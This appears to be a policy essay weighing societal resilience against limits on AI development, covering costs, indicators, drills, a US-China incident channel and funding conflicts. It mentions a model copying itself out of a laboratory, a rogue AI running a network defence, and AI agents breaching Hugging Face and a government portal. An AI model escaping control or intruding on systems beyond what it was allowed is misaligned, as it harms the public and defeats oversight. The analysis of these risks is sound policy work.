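Incident reporting is inexpensive and helps with almost any threat. Bengio and colleagues also call it one of the measures by which a society adapts, so it already counts as resilience. The claim that resilience is uniquely robust becomes easier to defend but less informative as its supporters count more policies as resilience.

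Mengesha proposes that, beyond reports of past incidents, a public authority describe possible emergencies, and that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan listing what would make them act and what they would do. One of his examples is a model that has copied itself out of a laboratory but has failed to improve itself. If a cloud company planned to wait for a government order, and the government planned to wait for a report from the company, anyone comparing the two plans would see that neither would act.

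Verified limits on development would help against all three kinds of danger, since no country would have the most dangerous AI, but they require rivals to cooperate. *foundational beliefs*, an online essay on AI strategy, argues that a treaty to pause AI might be a great option in some futures but is unrealistic if the United States and China are at war. Greater transparency at AI laboratories would be useful in many futures. The essay therefore recommends a portfolio of strategies.

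Limits on development hold up well whatever kind of AI arrives, but badly if politics turns hostile. Resilience depends more on the kind of AI but holds up well under hostile politics, because a town, for example, can buy a generator without the consent of Beijing or OpenAI. Gruetzemacher similarly describes resilience as politically tractable and ready to start immediately, unlike a pause or a solution to alignment. This advantage concerns how easily a government can act, and it doesn't make resilience the most robust policy once all the options are in place.

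### What resilience costs

The cost of resilience is uncertain because governments have funded so little of it for this purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention AISI grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that pledge covers.

Spending is low partly because whoever pays for resilience gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that a company exchanges data with 20 others, and that each of the 21 has a 5 per cent chance a year of an AI accident that spreads to all the rest. The company has about a 66 per cent chance of suffering at least one accident in a given year. If it eliminates its own risk, the chance is still 64 per cent. If all 21 companies cut their risk to 1 per cent, the chance falls to 19 per cent. Jackson describes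 the same problem after the attacks of 2001, when companies hesitated to protect themselves because they feared that others would not. Governments could help with tax credits, or by making companies liable for accidents they pass on.

#### Defences that exist only on paper

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". They write that procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is not.

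This uncertainty doesn't necessarily defeat the case for resilience. The table without far superhuman AI assumes that resilience leaves a loss of 40 in a rival's attack, but resilience would still have the lowest maximum regret at any loss below 70. But a government that wrongly trusts its defences may also take risks it would otherwise have avoided, such as connecting more of the power grid to an AI.

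#### Support for prevention

Resilience could also weaken support for prevention. Suppose resilience halves the harm from accidents people can recover from, but politicians then relax the rules on AI companies and every kind of AI disaster becomes 50 per cent more likely. The expected harm from recoverable accidents still falls by a quarter, so a government that counted only the accidents it could observe would think the policy had succeeded. But if resilience does nothing against a permanent loss of control, the expected harm from that rises by half.

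Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that resilience may become an "empty buzzword". They note that technology companies have used the word when opposing regulation. One could object, they write, that this use shifts responsibility to the people who have to adjust to AI.

Mengesha thinks prevention still has the higher expected benefit for reducing existential risk, but he supports more work on resilience because prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous incidents and 100 such incidents occur, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A society with no other defences has to keep tightening prevention, which can never be perfect. One way to protect both policies is to give them separate budgets and forbid companies from citing resilience measures, such as a town's generators,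 as a reason for weaker safety tests.

### How to measure resilience

A government that can't measure resilience won't know whether its money has bought any. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose three groups of indicators:

- Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health.
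- Coping capacity covers the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as medical stockpiles and the speed at which organisations install software updates.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training more security specialists and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, identified some possible improvements, including better medical stockpiles and closer attention to cybersecurity across government. It could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined what enough would be. Many of the sources only ranked countries against one another, so Australia could rise in a ranking merely because other countries got worse. The trial also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail.

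Some indicators are only loosely related to what they are supposed to measure. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from its number of users on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but most programmers have no experience defending critical infrastructure.

Combining the indicators into one score also causes a problem, because countries' rankings can depend on the weights. Suppose country A scores 80 for coping and 40 for adaptation, while country B scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 57.5. If adaptation counts twice as much as coping, B leads by 60 to about 53. Governments will be tempted to choose the weights that improve their own ranking.

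Simons and colleagues adapt the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and try it on Microsoft's public documents. A company can increase a society's vulnerability by deploying its agents widely, and can increase the society's coping capacity by giving customers tools to notice and stop failures. Public documents can show that a company offers these tools, but not whether customers have turned them on.

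Drills measure performance more directly. If s(t) is the share of normal service that people receive at time t, the total service lost is

∫ (1 − s(t)) dt

Suppose the water utility switches off its control software and supplies 60 per cent of normal demand for two days and 90 per cent for the next four. It loses the equivalent of 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2 days of water. A utility with no hand-operated valves that supplied nothing for three days would lose 3 days' worth. The lowest level of service measures how well the utility absorbs a shock, and the time until service returns to normal measures how well it recovers. If the utility loses 0.8 days of water in the same drill the following year, it has adapted.

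When a utility's staff plan their own drill, they mostly test the failures they expect. An outside team could choose the failure and keep it secret until the day of the drill, which would reveal more about how the utility handles surprises. No drill can imitate a far superhuman AI, so good results would mainly be evidence that the utility could withstand a rival state's AI or a moderately capable rogue AI.

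Researchers can use real failures to test whether the indicators predict anything. After the outages of November 2026, for example, they could compare hospitals' earlier scores with the number of operations each had to cancel. If the hospitals with high scores cancelled as many as the rest, the scores measure the wrong things.

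## Resilience as common ground between security hawks and people worried about loss of control

People who disagree about much of AI policy can agree that a hospital should be able to keep operating without its computers. An official who fears China, a researcher who fears rogue AI and a sceptic who fears neither can all support buying it a generator. They may still disagree about who should pay and what else the government should do.

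### Three groups

National-security hawks want the United States to stay ahead of China and to withstand an attack from it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that the country's power grids and financial networks were designed for threats that move at human speed. He wants them urgently rebuilt for "machine-speed defense".

In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, argues that towns should keep their own stocks of food, fuel and medicine. American states usually send one another help after a disaster, but an AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once. He also recommends the army's practice of having four ways to do anything essential. A water utility, for example, might have its control software, a second system kept offline, manual valves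 and a fleet of tanker lorries.

Some people who worry mainly about loss of control want resilience because it makes a rogue AI easier to stop. Gruetzemacher values the generator mainly because it makes an emergency shutdown easier to order. Others, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, expect resilience to help little against a superintelligence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a third view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think such policies would be hard to enforce and would make society depend on those few never failing. They prefer defences that work whoever has the AI, such as email filters that catch a phishing message regardless of which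 model wrote it. On this view, a backup generator is worth having because it helps during storms, criminal attacks and software faults.

Some people, such as Beall, belong to more than one group. He describes one race against China and another against time, in which humanity must prepare for AGI, and says, "We must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second." He thinks that no army or firewall could stop a superintelligence once it had escaped, so he proposes a treaty with China and alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that hardening would fail against a rogue superintelligence. Beall still wants hardening because of China, so his support for a hardened grid isn't evidence that he thinks it would also help against rogue AI.

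### What they have backed

The broadest statement of support came in July 2026, when the Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth area of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control. Bengio and colleagues said they did this because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that preventing harm was "insufficient" on its own. The paper's more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba. They also included staff of ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

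These people rarely agree on anything, and here they agreed only on what researchers should study. The Consensus describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy one, and notes that contributors disagree about how to rank its priorities. They did not have to choose between paying for generators and limiting AI training. Contributors came mainly from companies, universities, safety institutes and campaign groups, so the paper is better evidence about people who worry about AI safety than about defence officials.

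The clearest official support for resilience from the hawks' side is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, it put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and prioritize repairs. It also set up a 30-day government review of the most advanced models before release, but kept the review voluntary for fear of slowing the US in its race with China. Of the two measures, only the review, which restricts AI, had to be weakened to suit the hawks.

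Private funders have paid for some dual-purpose defences. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million to guard against catastrophic biological risks. The organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, is also a major funder of work on AI risk. Its biosecurity grants would also help against a hostile state's pathogen, though that is not their main purpose.

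#### The $25 billion

The largest sum that people associate with AI resilience is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion. When the foundation announced the money in October 2025, Taylor (2025) said in *Built to benefit everyone* that it would go to both curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience", but not how much each would get or by when. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* wrongly treats the whole sum as a commitment to societal resilience.

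Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation's own account of the programme, confirms that the $25 billion covers both causes "in the years ahead". In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of the pledge. Even this is a large increase for the foundation, which gave away about $7.6 million for all purposes in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

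The resilience programme covers biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The biological part favours defences that work against any pathogen, including indoor air cleaning and protective equipment. The cyber part is meant for organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, which could include a small town's water utility. In both parts Zaremba mainly has human attackers in mind, while AI that escapes control comes under model safety. The foundation could therefore pay for a defence that stops human attackers and rogue AI alike without arguing that it works against both.

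### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel through which the United States and China would tell each other about AI incidents. The governments also agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which agree on the substance, though the talks are a "Super Intelligence" dialogue in the American text and an AI dialogue in the Chinese one.

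Each group can support the channel for its own reasons. Hawks get a way to avoid a war over an attack that nobody ordered. People worried about loss of control get an early warning, and perhaps help finding copies of a rogue AI. Those who see AI as a normal technology can compare the channel to rival aircraft makers sharing accident information.

The announcement of the US-China AI incident channel left out most of the details needed to make it work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He adds that both governments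 would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents.

The Hugging Face breach shows why domestic reporting has to come first, since OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents to the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials could not have explained the attack to Beijing during that time, even with a perfect hotline, and China might have spent those days deciding how to retaliate.

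A channel between two rivals also leaves out other countries. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country's allies have good reason to fear its AI projects, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them too. By this argument, Australia needs a warning from the United States as much as China does.

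On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The two governments can evidently cooperate on accidents while trying to hold each other back, though no publicly known incident has yet tested the channel.

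### Where agreement ends

The sharpest disagreement is about racing. Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Someone who expects those laboratories to lose control of their models would see this as the main threat. Bengio and colleagues reject the idea of an adversarial race, which they think serves no country's people if it means cutting corners on safety. Hawks are also divided, since Beall wants to outcompete China commercially and militarily but says the race to AGI can only be "survived". Jackson's argument that resilience gives a country a competitive advantage may win over more hawks, but it could also make other people suspect that resilience measures are meant to make racing safer.

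The groups divide differently over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Beall wants to bar American companies from publishing the weights of models above a certain capability threshold. Many people worried about loss of control agree, because nobody can recall a model after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare for the spread of AI than try to prevent it. Buterin also wants capabilities to spread, although he does worry about loss of control.

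A ban on open models in one country would achieve less than its supporters hope. According to the Singapore Consensus, open models are between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Small Wars Journal says that companies are already using powerful Chinese open models. If Chinese developers keep publishing them, an American ban would gain a delay of some months at most. The overstretched volunteers in the earlier example would fix 150 of their 1,000 flaws in three months and 600 in twelve. The delay is worth having if people use it for repairs, so a ban and a repair effort work better together than either does alone.

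The groups also differ on secrecy. Beall would end AI research partnerships between the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua University because he regards Tsinghua as linked to the Chinese army. The steering committee of the Singapore Consensus includes two members from each university. Sharing a defence with every country makes it more useful against rogue AI, since an AI shut out of American data centres could run in Chinese ones, but may make it less useful against China, whose engineers could study it. Patches for widely used software are easy to share because they reach everyone anyway, but a detailed map of a grid's backup systems is harder to share.

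Secrecy about AI projects can be dangerous too. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid hardening these projects so heavily that rivals see a drastic escalation, and to let rivals verify what happens inside them. This is consistent with hardening hospitals but conflicts with Beall's wish to protect the leading laboratories much as the government protects defence contractors, unless that protection keeps out thieves while still admitting inspectors.

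#### Supplement or replacement

The deepest disagreement is over whether resilience should supplement limits on AI development or replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to largely replace drastic limits, while Gruetzemacher and Mengesha want it in addition to prevention.

Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's resilience programme, has made statements that could support either position. He told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that "there is no way to align fire" and that people need to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath took the word "resilience" as a sign that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. But in his own essay, Zaremba calls alignment "critical" and central to the foundation's work.

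His comparison with electricity lends some support to limits. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, electrical codes and independent testing laboratories made electricity safe, and several of these restrict what manufacturers may sell and how builders may install it. If a city had responded to the early electrocutions only by training more doctors, it would have been resilient in a narrow sense, but many more people would have died.

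### Who should pay

Critics can object that AI developers favour resilience because it shifts the cost and the duty of care to others. If a company releases an unsafe model, it keeps the revenue while hospitals have to buy backups, utilities train staff and volunteers repair software.

Some of OpenAI's conduct fits this charge. In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company pledged $1 billion for the cyber defence of essential services. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the pledge as subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools. A utility might benefit greatly from these tools, but it would also become a customer of the company whose models it may need protection from.

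The foundation has a related conflict of interest. It holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion, and Taylor writes that the stake will gain value as OpenAI succeeds. Strict limits on AI development could lower that value and leave less money for resilience. This gives the foundation a reason to prefer resilience measures such as air filters to limits on AI development, even if its staff are sincere.

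The usual reply is that a society that relies on prevention alone is exposed when prevention fails. American safety rules also do not restrain a model that the Chinese army trains for itself. Both the charge and the reply can be right, as an example shows. Suppose a new model would cause an expected harm of 10. The developer could spend 4 on safeguards that prevent 80 per cent of it, or the public could spend 8 on resilience that prevents all of it.

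| Policy | Developer spends | Public spends | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Resilience only | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Safeguards and a little resilience | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Society does best with the combination of safeguards and a small amount of resilience, which halves the harm that gets past the safeguards. But a developer that pays for none of the harm does best with resilience only, which costs it nothing. Making the developer liable would change its choice, since it would rather spend 4 than risk paying 10.

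The Singapore Consensus says that prevention has gaps, but also that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. It recommends stronger incentives and accountability so that companies use those methods.

When a defence protects against both a rival state's AI and rogue AI, it is harder to decide who should pay for it. Taxpayers normally pay for defence against foreign governments, while a company should pay for accidents with its own products. A hospital's generator helps whether China or a rogue AI cuts the power, so there is no clear way to split its cost. The government could charge AI developers a fee to cover a fixed share of such projects. Hawks might object that the fee would slow American companies down, even though it would fund defences they want.

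### Two proposals

Suppose Congress considers two bills. One would pay to repair the software and equipment of power stations, water utilities and hospitals. The other would pay for an AI that defends the country's networks and can disconnect machines without human approval.

The table gives each group an invented set of probabilities for what will happen over the next few years. The repairs cost 3 and prevent 20 units of harm in any of the three events. The AI-run defence also costs 3. It prevents 40 units if a rival attacks, but only 5 if criminals attack or equipment breaks down, because its false alarms also cause outages. If an AI goes rogue, the AI-run defence adds 60 units of harm, since the rogue AI may be the one running it. The last three columns show the expected benefit of each proposal minus its cost.

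| Group | Rival attacks | AI goes rogue | Criminals or breakdowns | Repairs | AI-run defence | AI that only warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 15% | 1% | 4% | +1 | +2.6 | +2.25 |
| People worried about loss of control | 3% | 14% | 3% | +1 | −10.05 | +0.45 |
| People who see AI as normal | 4% | 1% | 15% | +1 | −1.25 | +0.6 |

All three groups support the repairs because, although they disagree about how likely each event is, each puts the total probability of something going wrong at 20 per cent. A group would stop supporting the repairs if its total fell below 15 per cent. Only one group supports the AI-run defence, because the value of that defence depends on which event occurs.

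Support for the repairs looks fairly strong. The Treasury's clearinghouse, Franco's essay and the Singapore Consensus all favour finding and fixing flaws in critical systems. The coalition could still split over details such as disclosure. An intelligence agency may want to keep a newly found flaw secret so that it can spy on China, which would leave an American hospital with the same flaw exposed to a rogue AI. A repair bill would need a rule for such cases, such as requiring agencies to disclose any flaw that affects essential services.

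Even the hawks disagree about AI-run defence. Beall wants defence at machine speed. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Franco, however, wants two trustworthy people to approve some sensitive cyber operations, as they would a nuclear launch. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and skills in the military as it adopts AI. Neither had passed when Frudd wrote in November.

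The agreement between Trump and Xi may not settle the matter, because it concerns major military operations, and using an AI to disconnect an infected substation at home might not count as one. The agreement would be much more relevant if the same AI could also attack the foreign computer behind the intrusion. A bill could permit the disconnection but not the attack by allowing the AI to act only on American networks.

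The last column of the table shows a compromise, an AI that watches the networks and warns people but cannot disconnect anything. It prevents 30 units of harm from a rival and 15 in each of the other cases, at the same cost of 3, so all three groups now gain. Hawks gain slightly less than they would from the AI-run version, and would have to accept that some attacks succeed before a person responds. If attackers become so fast that warnings arrive too late, the AI will prevent less harm from a rival, and if that figure falls to 15, hawks will no longer gain. They would then have good reason to ask for more automation.
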